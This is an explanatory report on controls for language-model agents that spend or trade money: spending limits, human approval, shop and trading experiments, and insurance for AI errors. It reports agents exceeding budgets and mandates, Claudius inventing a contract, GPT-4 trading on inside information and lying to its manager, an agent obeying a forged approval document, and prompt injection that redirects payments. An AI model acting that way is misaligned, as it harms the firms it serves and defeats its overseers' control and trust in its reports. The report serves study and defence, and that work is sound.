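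A first payment to a new supplier deserves approval even if it is small, as does any payment that the firm cannot reverse. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the American standards agency, warns that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion". Each extra trigger for approval adds to the burden on the people approving, so a firm should drop triggers that almost never lead to a rejection, after using false proposals to check that the low rejection rate isn't due to inattention.

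Anthropic's current design for Claude Code is similar. The classifier handles routine actions but should never approve certain others, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A payment system could also return to human approval after repeated blocks, since an agent that keeps trying to exceed its mandate has probably misunderstood the task or read something malicious.

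## Experiments with language models that buy, sell and negotiate

Since 2025, researchers have given language-model agents real or simulated money and recorded what the agents did with it. The agents sold goods below cost, agreed to prices above their budgets and took the first offer they received. Ordinary software could have blocked the sales below cost and the purchases over budget, because each check only compares two numbers, but it could have done much less to prevent poor bargains. A few experiments ran trading agents with and without automatic limits, but none of these tested human approval.

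### A shop in the lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI testing company that had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business. The real shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

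The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic's staff. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit. The published excerpt of those instructions contains no minimum price or limit on discounts.

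The shop lost money. Its largest single loss came from tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke. Claudius bought them in quantity and sold them for less than it had paid. The table lists this and other mistakes, each with a rule that ordinary software could have enforced.

| Mistake | Possible rule outside the model | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | The checkout refuses any price below cost | Yes, if the cost is on record |
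| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Software creates every payment request | Yes |
| Gave discounts and free goods to staff who asked | A weekly cap on their total value | It would have limited the loss |
| Announced the end of discount codes and brought them back within days | Only a person can create a code | Yes |
| Did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | None | No |

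The checkout could not have applied the rule on cost to the cubes, because Claudius quoted prices for them before finding out what they cost. A better rule would block any quote until a supplier's price is on record.

Claudius also reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. A firm therefore needs its own record of what an agent has agreed to, taken from the actual messages and documents.

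### Procedures and an artificial boss

Anthropic's December 2025 report *Project Vend* describes a more successful second phase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Its new instructions made Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Better tools also helped, because Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect a customer's money before ordering.

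There is no way to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic also moved to newer models (Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), rewrote other instructions and added two more agents. Staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts too, which by itself would have raised profits. With four machines, Anthropic could have introduced the procedures at two of them first and compared the results. The comparison would have been small, but it would have separated the effect of the procedures from that of the newer models.

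One of the new agents, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which, unlike discounts, gave up the whole price of an item. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour.

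The move from discounts to refunds suggests that limiting one kind of concession leads an agent to offer another. A firm should therefore cap the combined value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts. Seymour announced a minimum profit margin of 50 per cent, but only in a message to Claudius. Building the same rule into the checkout software would have applied it to every sale.

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. For example, an employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling the difference in cash if the price changed. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The contract was worth only $260, so a spending limit would probably not have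 stopped it. A mandate listing the kinds of contract the agent could make would have stopped it, as long as software enforced the list.

Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. Anthropic gave it no way to pay in this phase, so it had to ask a person each time it wanted to buy something. Anthropic does not report how many purchases people refused, so readers cannot tell from the results whether this approval step saved any money.

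Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. They also produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions. Seymour accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. The power to change who approves what should be in software that the agents cannot edit, so that a customer cannot remove an approver with a message.

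### A spending cap and a three-year lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude agent named Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

The lease comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. A spending cap applies only to payments, so an agent could sign a lease like this one and stay under the cap for the first year. Andon Labs avoided the problem by handling the lease itself. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that people also helped with permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, and the guarantee means that Andon Labs bears the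 cost of such scheduling mistakes instead of the workers.

The Ukrainian article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (bzh.life) reports that Luna also applied for credit. As with Robinhood's trading accounts, capping the agent's own money does not limit the loss if the agent can borrow. The article puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000 and mentions that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the shop was still losing money in September. New shops often lose money under human managers too, so these losses are weak evidence about Luna's judgement.

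### Budgets that exist only in the prompt

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents break their limits, which a single shop cannot show. They had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's cost. This design gives about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. GPT-4o read the messages and decided whether the two sides had agreed.

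The buyers had instructions not to exceed the budget "under any circumstances", and the sellers had instructions not to sell below cost. No software enforced either rule. The table shows how often five of the nine models broke these rules, as a share of all negotiations.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
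| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

(The paper's text gives GPT-3.5 a rate of over 10 per cent for breaking budgets, which does not match its own table.)

These averages understate the problem for a buyer with a tight budget. Models overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price, since a seller rarely asks for more than that price. If each budget was used equally often, the overspending rate at those three was five-thirds of the average, or nearly 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

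A hard limit would have prevented every one of these violations, but only if it blocked the message accepting the offer and not just the payment. If an agent with a budget of $20,000 writes "Agreed, $21,000" to a car dealer, a payment system with a $20,000 limit would refuse to pay, but the buyer may already have a binding contract and owe the dealer damages. As the Quoine case showed, courts can hold firms to the contracts their programs make.

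Software can easily compare two numbers, but in an ordinary conversation it cannot reliably tell whether "that works for me, if you include the mats" is an acceptance. Zhu and colleagues needed another language model to decide this. It would be safer if both sides agreed in advance that only a structured order, with the price in its own field, can form a contract.

Some buyer agents that could spend 20 per cent more than the retail price also overpaid, staying within budget but paying more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised the price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

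The budget did not prevent overpayment and may have encouraged it. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. A principal should therefore set the limit near the item's expected price, even if they could afford more. They could also keep the true limit in the payment software and give the model a lower target, so that the model cannot reveal the true limit. However, the model might then reject an acceptable deal.

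Weak bargaining can cost a seller more than broken limits. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself. That figure refers to the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as earnings, and the effect on profit is much larger. One car in their data has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The seller would make a profit of about $3,750 at the average discount DeepSeek-R1 gave itself. At GPT-3.5's average discount, the profit would be about $715, and a rule against selling below cost would still allow the sale.

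GPT-4o estimated the costs in the study, so dealers' true margins may differ. The researchers did little to improve the agents' instructions, which probably made the agents look worse than a careful firm's would.

### Taking the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents could compare several sellers, as real buyers usually do. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive priced proposals and pay for one. Because it accepted a proposal by paying for it, a limit on its payments would also have limited its contracts.

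The researchers measured each result in dollars:

*benefit = value × fit − price*

Here *fit* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. For example, a meal with an average price of $12 is worth $24 to the customer, who gains $13 by paying $11 for the right meal and loses $11 by paying the same for the wrong one.

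Some models came close to the highest possible total benefit when they were shown only the three most suitable businesses. They did worse with more realistic searches. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Part of the explanation may be that agents rarely waited for a second proposal. They accepted the first in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. A business therefore gained far more from answering quickly than from offering a better price. The related test of search order used identical businesses. If their proposals were also identical, customers in that test were no worse off for taking the first one. They would be worse off only when a better offer came later.

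A spending limit does not stop an agent from favouring the first offer, because that offer can be well within budget. Software could hold back all proposals until three have arrived, or until ten minutes have passed, and then show them to the agent together. This would remove most of the advantage of replying quickly. It might not remove the bias completely, since one small model, Qwen3-4B, also favoured businesses in a particular position on a list.

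In another test, businesses tried to cheat by advertising invented awards or reviews, or by using prompt injection. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the businesses using it, but it had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A dishonest business can charge a normal price, so a limit on payment size would not catch it. A list of approved sellers would work, but it would defeat the purpose of searching an open market.

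Bansal and colleagues suggest that people should keep control of important purchases, but did not test this. An approver who sees only the chosen offer cannot tell whether the agent ignored a better one, so the approval screen should also show the rejected offers.

### Forbidden trades

The mistakes described so far look like incompetence. In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the best-known experiment on deliberate misconduct. It had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio at a firm under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger. In most runs it bought shares on the tip, although management disapproved of insider trading, and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the purchase.

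A firm should not rely on an agent's own explanation of a trade. It can keep a list of companies it must not trade in and have its software block those orders, but nobody will know to add a company to the list if only the agent has seen the inside information. The firm could also scan the agent's incoming messages for inside information before the agent reads them, though the scan would miss some.

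Newer models do refuse some misconduct. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design a spoofing strategy that would evade a simulated market's surveillance. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help detect spoofing instead. This is encouraging, but the request stated its purpose openly, whereas GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment had an ordinary task and came across a forbidden way to do it better. A model that refuses every open request could still take that kind of shortcut.

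Without Sonnet's help, an ordinary search program found ways to split orders so that the surveillance rules missed them. A firm that relies on its model's refusals therefore has no protection against a person who uses a different tool.

### Trading with and without limits

The main experiment in *TradeGauntlet* tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on legitimate trading tasks under different controls. The models traded on a simulated exchange in 12-minute sessions, making a decision every minute. In half the sessions they had to buy 40 lots of an asset cheaply, and in the rest they acted as market makers. Some sessions only capped the agent's total position, while others also limited the size and number of its orders and included a check against *self-matching*, in which an account trades with itself. Self-matching can make a market look busier than it is, so exchanges and regulators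 treat it as a problem even when it is accidental.

Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. As a market maker, Sonnet often matched its own orders unless something stopped it. The last column shows how much it both bought and sold, a measure of how well it did as a market maker.

| Instructions | Extra limits | Sessions with a self-match | Average amount traded (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|
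| Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | All | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Task and a one-sentence reminder about conduct | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Task and reminder | All | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Nandi and colleagues note that the counts of zero self-matches don't show that the agent avoided trading with itself, because the software rejected any order that would have matched one of the agent's own. Sonnet still sent 16 such orders, which the limits blocked. A broker that counted only completed trades would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned not to send them.

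The limits reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15 per cent on average, but most of that reduction had little to do with self-matching. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against quoting at too many different prices. A broker concerned only with self-matching could drop that rule and would probably lose much less trade, but it would then need another way to deal with traders who use many price levels to mislead the market.

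The reminder cut the number of sessions in which Sonnet matched its own orders from ten to two, with no clear loss of trade. It did not help Haiku, which matched its own orders in only three of 240 sessions without the extra limits. With the reminder, Haiku traded 2.8 lots less and was no less likely to set off an alert. A reminder is worth testing on each model because it takes almost no effort to write, but it cannot replace a limit, since Sonnet still matched its own orders in two of 30 sessions.

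*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared a simulated agent that could hold up to 20 per cent of its money in one position with one that could hold up to 50 per cent. The stricter limit roughly halved the average return, from 0.459 to 0.243, but it also produced the smallest falls in value. A firm that limits risk should expect this, because it gives up some gains to avoid large losses. Removing the risk controls altogether gave a slightly higher return than the 50 per cent limit, 0.468, so a test that ranked agents by return alone would favour the agent with no controls.

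A limit also has to match the way an agent loses money. *LiveOption* (2026) tested models that traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Some agents sent the instruction to close a position twice, and the second order opened a new position in the opposite direction. The researchers replayed the recorded decisions with a check that blocked this error. The worst result stayed the same in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in the other it improved from a loss of 7.4 per cent to a loss of 4.6 per cent. Most of the worst losses therefore had other causes. The replay could not show how an agent would have reacted to a rejected order.

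### Which limits do real agents have?

In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 systems for trading options with language models, including agent interfaces from eight brokers. Of the 22 that could place orders, only ten enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. Seventeen of the 26 could trade without any required human step.

Even a working limit on order size may not control the loss. Suppose an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the buyer asks, and buys another that lets it sell the same shares at $95. It receives a net $100 for the pair, so the most it can lose is $400. If it leaves out the second option and still receives $100, it could lose $9,900, although the order is no larger. An attacker could cause this by publishing an article that describes the second option as a waste of money.

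The right control here calculates the largest possible loss and blocks the order if that loss is too high. Wang and Saxena found it in only four of the 22 systems. Thirteen of the 26 could reach a loss with no upper limit. One broker, tastytrade, requires a trial run before each order, but the same agent runs the trial and places the order, so the trial can catch a malformed order but adds no independent judgement. Another broker, Alpaca, asks for no confirmation in its agent interface but rejects uncovered options, such as the $9,900 position, whatever the customer's trading level, which is better protection against this danger than tastytrade's trial run.

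*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that papers often mention hard limits and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

### Newer models and larger stakes

Most of the models in these experiments are already out of date, and Zhu and colleagues tested none newer than 2025. They found that larger Qwen models bargained better than smaller ones, and they report that better negotiators made fewer serious mistakes, with a correlation of −0.67. With only six models, chance could easily produce a correlation that strong. GPT-4o-mini kept to its budget better than o3, the stronger negotiator.

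Later models still lose money to fraud: in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year, and all of them paid fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 lost the smallest share of its purchasing budget and Qwen3.5-Plus the largest, a share more than 160 times as large. Over half of this money went on defective goods. Their prices were within the normal range, so a price limit would not have flagged the purchases. Holding back part of each payment until someone had inspected the goods would have helped more.

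The ranking of the models is unreliable, however. Each model ran the business only five times, and for 15 of the 18, the standard deviation of the share lost to fraud across runs was larger than the average. One bad order could move a model several places in the ranking. The model with the highest profit was also among the worst at avoiding fraud, so a firm that chose an agent by its profits could end up with one that is easy to cheat.

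These experiments overstate some risks and understate others because the stakes are small. Anthropic's employees and the Wall Street Journal's reporters enjoyed trying to trick the agent running a vending machine, and ordinary customers would try less hard. Professional fraudsters would try much harder if the agent controlled a company's bank account. In a simulated market, an agent's orders cannot set off the kind of price falls that made Citigroup's mistake so expensive.

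Short experiments say even less about rare disasters. If an agent makes no serious error in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about

*3 / n*

with 95 per cent confidence. Sonnet 5.5 set off no alert in 120 sessions of the buying task, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because many sessions used the same market conditions. A broker with 10,000 such sessions a day could therefore face 250 alerts a day from an agent that had passed the test perfectly.

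## Insurance for trading mistakes and AI errors

When a mistaken trade gets past every control and cannot be undone, the trading firm usually bears the loss. Conventional insurance can pay for claims by clients and for theft by employees, but it seldom pays for a firm's own losing trades. The new policies for AI errors mostly don't cover those losses either, and their coverage limits are small compared with a loss like Knight's.

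### What conventional policies pay for

Suppose an investment manager's algorithm buys $2 million of the wrong company's shares for a pension fund, and the shares fall by 5 per cent before anyone notices. The fund has lost $100,000. If it claims the money from the manager, the manager's errors and omissions insurance can pay the claim and legal costs, minus a deductible. The deductible is the first part of any loss, which the manager pays itself.

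The manager might prefer to repay the fund before the fund complains. Ordinary errors and omissions cover may not pay then, because nobody has made a claim. *Cost-of-correction cover*, which some managers add, is meant for these repayments. It usually applies only if the client would have had a valid claim, and the insurer usually has to agree to the payment first. This cover is sensible because it gives a firm a reason to admit its mistakes early.

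If the algorithm had bought the shares for the manager's own account, neither kind of insurance would pay, because the loss would be first-party, with no client to compensate.

A *financial institution bond* is an insurance policy that covers some first-party losses, mainly from theft, forgery and dishonest employees. Continental Insurance Company's *Financial Institution Bond* (2016), a brokers' version issued to an Illinois firm, has a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $75,000. It covers an employee's dishonesty only if the employee showed "manifest intent" to cause the firm a loss and gained financially from it, not counting salary and bonuses. The bond excludes most other losses that employees cause, so it does not cover honest trading mistakes.

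Tokio Marine HCC's *Financial Institution Bond* (1986), a version for banks, is stricter. It excludes any loss "resulting directly or indirectly from trading, with or without the knowledge of the Insured". The only exceptions concern forgery and faulty securities documents, so the exclusion applies even when a dishonest employee does the trading. Such clauses date back to at least 1938, when an American appeal case, *In Re Schluter, Green & Co*, dealt with a bond that excluded losses from trading, "actual or fictitious".

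PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institution Crime Policy for Banks and Savings Institutions* (2014) describes another standard policy, which covered trading losses if an employee had dishonestly meant the bank to lose money, but not if the employee had been careless. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2020), the form that replaced it excludes trading from its basic cover for employee dishonesty. Brokers may have better protection against rogue traders, because FINRA requires their bonds to cover fraudulent trading up to the full minimum amount.

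Insurers have good reason to avoid covering trading losses, since an outsider can rarely tell a mistake from a bad bet. If a policy paid for mistaken trades, a firm could keep the profits from its good trades and report the bad ones as errors. Language-model agents could make such claims harder to check, because an agent can give a false reason for a trade, as GPT-4 did in Apollo Research's experiment.

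### Three losses tested against the wording

The table applies typical wording to three earlier cases. The firms' actual policies may have been different.

| Loss | Errors and omissions | Cost of correction | Financial institution bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, $460 million on its own positions | No, clients did not lose this money | No, there was no client to repay | No, the technician was not dishonest |
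| AXA Rosenberg, $217 million lost by clients | In principle, but the concealment gives the insurer reasons to refuse | Possibly, if the firm had reported the error at once | No, the coding error was honest |
| Two Sigma, $165 million repaid to clients | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not, even if the allegations are true |

Knight is the clearest case, because its loss was first-party, came from trading and involved no theft, so it fails every test. Even if a $1 million bond had paid in full, it would have covered about six seconds of losses at that morning's average rate.

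AXA Rosenberg's loss began with a faulty service that cost clients money, which is what errors and omissions insurance is meant to cover. But such policies usually exclude errors that the firm already knew about when it bought the cover. One executive knew of the error from June 2009, and clients heard only in April 2010. If the firm renewed its policy in between, the insurer could have argued that the firm had hidden a known problem. The outcome might have depended on whether that executive's knowledge counted as the firm's, much as *Quoine* depended on whose knowledge counted as B2C2's. An insurer would also be unlikely to pay the $25 million penalty.

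The bond would not have helped AXA Rosenberg, partly because Continental's wording excludes losses from transactions in customers' accounts unless an employee steals from them. Simpson Thacher (2025), a law firm, describes a New York ruling that shows how narrow these bonds are. A firm had settled with its clients over an employee's fraud, and the court held that the bond did not cover the settlements. The court rejected the firm's argument that it would have lost the same amount by repaying the clients voluntarily.

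More surprisingly, a bond written for embezzlement, like Continental's, does not fit the Two Sigma case, even though prosecutors allege fraud by an employee. They allege that Jian Wu distorted models to earn a larger bonus and gained about $23 million through his pay, but Continental's bond does not count pay as a financial benefit. Nothing in the charges indicates that he wanted the firm to lose money, either.

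This coverage fits a language-model agent even less well. Continental's bond defines an employee mainly as a "natural person" whom the firm pays and controls, which an agent is not. It would also be hard to prove that a program had a manifest intent to harm the firm. If a criminal hijacked the agent by prompt injection, the firm might claim under the bond's extension for computer fraud, which covers fraudulent entries of electronic data. The insurer could reply that the criminal only wrote a web page and that the firm's own agent selected the page and read it.

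Chubb, an insurer, says one AI incident could trigger several types of policy, including cyber, crime, errors and omissions, and directors' and officers' insurance. When the policies come from different insurers, each may argue that another should pay.

### The generative-AI exclusions of January 2026

Many policies do not mention AI but may still cover an AI error because nothing in them excludes it. Insurers call this *silent cover*. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes cites a study that found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. Insurers have neither priced nor planned for this risk, and some are now excluding it.

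The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers. From January 2026, insurers could add three exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (harms such as defamation). The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

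ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. This definition includes language-model agents but not fixed-rule programs like Knight's router.

The exclusions change very little for trading losses. A firm that loses $10 million on a mistaken order has not injured anyone, damaged property or defamed anyone, so its general liability policy would not have paid before 2026 either. The exclusions would matter if, for example, a trading firm's agent posted a false claim that a rival was bankrupt and the rival sued for defamation.

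Exclusions in errors and omissions policies are a bigger concern, because those policies pay clients' claims. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. The exclusion applies to any use or development of AI. An investment manager with this exclusion could lose its cover for client claims when it replaces an analyst with an AI agent, even though it still sells the same service.

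In July 2026 it was not yet known how many insurers would use the ISO exclusions, and Insurance Journal reports that competition may discourage some from doing so. Willis, a broker cited by Rosanes, found that within a year professional liability insurers had gone from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely. A trading firm should therefore read its errors and omissions policy closely at renewal. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, suggests asking how the policy defines a loss "caused by AI" and whether the insurer alone decides.

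### Policies written for AI errors

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold AI cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. The company describes the trigger as an unexpected error in a model's daily performance and says the cover suits frequent, small losses. Typically, the seller of a model guarantees its performance to a customer, and the policy reimburses the seller if the model doesn't meet the guarantee.

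A version sold with the insurer Mosaic began in February 2026 with up to €15 million of cover, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy target, which the insurer sets separately for each model. Cyberattacks and outages do not trigger a payout.

Insurance tied to an accuracy target can fail to cover large losses. Suppose the seller of a payment agent guarantees that 99.5 per cent of payments will be correct and insures that guarantee, and the agent makes 100,000 payments a month. The policy pays if 1,000 payments of $200 go wrong, because accuracy falls to 99 per cent, but it pays nothing if the only error is a single payment of $20 million, because accuracy is still 99.999 per cent. A trading firm would need a target set in dollars lost.

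Munich Re also covers models that firms build for themselves. It gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with its own AI, but worries about losing the protection its professional indemnity insurance gave it against valuations that were too high. A performance guarantee suits this case well because the bank makes many similar valuations and can eventually compare them with sale prices.

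Armilla's policy, launched in April 2025, covers legal liability when, according to Armilla, an AI system fails to perform as intended and somebody suffers damages. Chaucer, the Lloyd's underwriter that leads the policy, includes invented outputs, *model drift* (a gradual decline in a model's performance) and the cost of defending claims. Armilla (2026) announced a higher limit of $25 million per organisation and better cover for autonomous agents.

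The policy covers third-party losses, so it could help an investment manager whose agent misread a client's instructions, but it would not help a firm like Knight. An insurer can price such a policy well only if it knows how the model performs now and how quickly that performance is likely to decline. This is difficult to know if the supplier can update the model at any time.

Armilla and Chaucer also sell a combined product. Armilla says Chaucer's cyber and technology policy covers security breaches, outages and failures of technology services, while a separate policy covers AI errors. It could be hard to tell which policy applies to a loss. If the connection to an exchange fails and an agent responds by sending the same order 500 times, both an outage and an AI error have caused the loss. Chaucer backs both policies, which should reduce the incentive to argue over which one pays.

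The third case links insurance to AIUC-1, a technical standard for firms that sell or use AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and revises it every quarter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and finds that only AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores in performance tests. For instance, an agent must pass outside tests for invented answers and have specific safeguards against them. The report discloses that three of its contributors, including the lead author, work for AIUC.

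Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, describes the linked insurance in a promotional article. The audit determines the price, and testers retest the agent at least quarterly. The policy covers losses from invented answers, leaked data and "faulty tool actions". A wrong order that an agent places through a broker's software is presumably a faulty tool action, so of these three products this one comes closest to covering an agent's mistaken trade. Whether it would pay for losses on the firm's own account depends on the policy wording. According to Trout and colleagues, the highest limits on standalone AI policies are $50 million, about a ninth of Knight's loss.

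Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying models, because too many clients depend on the same few suppliers. Three companies account for over 80 per cent of the models that businesses use. This exclusion would make the cover much less valuable, since an agent's worst mistakes may well come from its underlying model. It would also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a client's mistake in setting up the agent.

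### How correlated failures change the price

Suppose a trading firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $20 million through a faulty agent, and an insurer agrees to cover this first-party loss. The policy has a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit. If the loss occurs, the firm bears the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the firm bears the remaining $9 million. The insurer's expected payout is

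*0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 a year*

The insurer must charge more than this, because it needs enough capital to survive a bad year and its investors want a return on that capital. In *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose a premium with two parts, the expected payout (plus a margin) and a charge for holding capital. Leaving out the margin, the formula is

*premium = expected payout + k × (tail loss − expected payout)*

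where *k* is the yearly return that investors require. The *tail loss* is the average payout in the worst years, here the worst 1 per cent of them. Economists call this measure conditional value-at-risk.

Suppose the insurer has 100 such clients and *k* is 10 per cent. In one version of the example, each client's agent fails independently. In the other, all 100 agents use the same model, and a fault in it makes them all fail together.

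| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payouts per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 13% | 98% |
| Tail loss | $65 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per client | about $245,000 | $1.18 million |

Each client is equally risky in both columns, but the shared model makes the cover almost five times as expensive. Reducing the shared risk may not lower the premium much. If half of each client's 2 per cent risk came from the shared model and half from the client's own mistakes, all 100 clients would still fail in the worst 1 per cent of years, and the premium would stay at about $1.18 million.

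An insurer that relied on its own claims record could easily miss this danger. With one shared model, it has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. It might conclude that a price of $245,000 was far too high, cut it, and then face $1 billion of claims at once.

Real clients fall somewhere between the two columns. Firms that use the same model give it different instructions, tools and limits, so a fault might affect twenty of them instead of a hundred. Hard limits outside the model can keep a shared fault from causing losses at many firms at once. If an insurer knows which models its clients use, it can also limit how many clients it accepts that use any one model.

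### Making a model's settings a condition of cover

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also show how an insurer could reduce the risk itself. Their method is for models that sort cases into two groups, such as payments to allow and payments to block. The model scores how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, and the firm blocks every payment that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

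Suppose a missed fraud costs a firm $50,000 and blocking an honest payment costs it $20. Allowing a payment with a 10 per cent chance of fraud then costs $5,000 on average, while blocking it costs $18. To minimise its average cost, the firm should block any payment with more than about a 0.04 per cent chance of fraud, even though it would make the fewest mistakes by blocking only payments that are more likely to be fraudulent than honest.

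Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki go further and choose the threshold that minimises the tail loss, because extreme losses largely determine how much capital the insurer needs. The insurer then makes that threshold a condition of the policy. They prove that the extra tail loss grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from the best threshold, so a large error adds far more to it than a small one.

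One test of the method used AI that reads mammograms, where a missed cancer can cost nearly $1 million in liability and a false alarm about $1,200. Choosing the most accurate threshold raised tail risk by 77 per cent in screening and by 297 per cent in diagnosis. Badly calibrated firms gained most from the insurance because it made them change their threshold. Some firms whose thresholds were already partly right were worse off under a strict requirement, so an insurer should allow some flexibility. These results come from a model with estimated costs, and no insurer has tested them on paying clients.

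The method assumes that the insurer can see and enforce the threshold and knows how large the losses could be. These assumptions are realistic for a program that only allows or blocks payments. A trading agent has no single setting to adjust, since it can choose among thousands of orders and contracts. An insurer could instead require a hard limit on how much the agent can lose. Wang and Saxena found such a limit in only four of 22 trading systems.

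*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing agents' risks from traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would suit trading agents better than a single threshold, because an insurer could see the orders that a limit blocked as well as those that caused losses.

### Does insurance reduce losses?

AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer loses money when its clients make mistakes, so it has reason to audit them, charge careful firms less and insist on certain controls.

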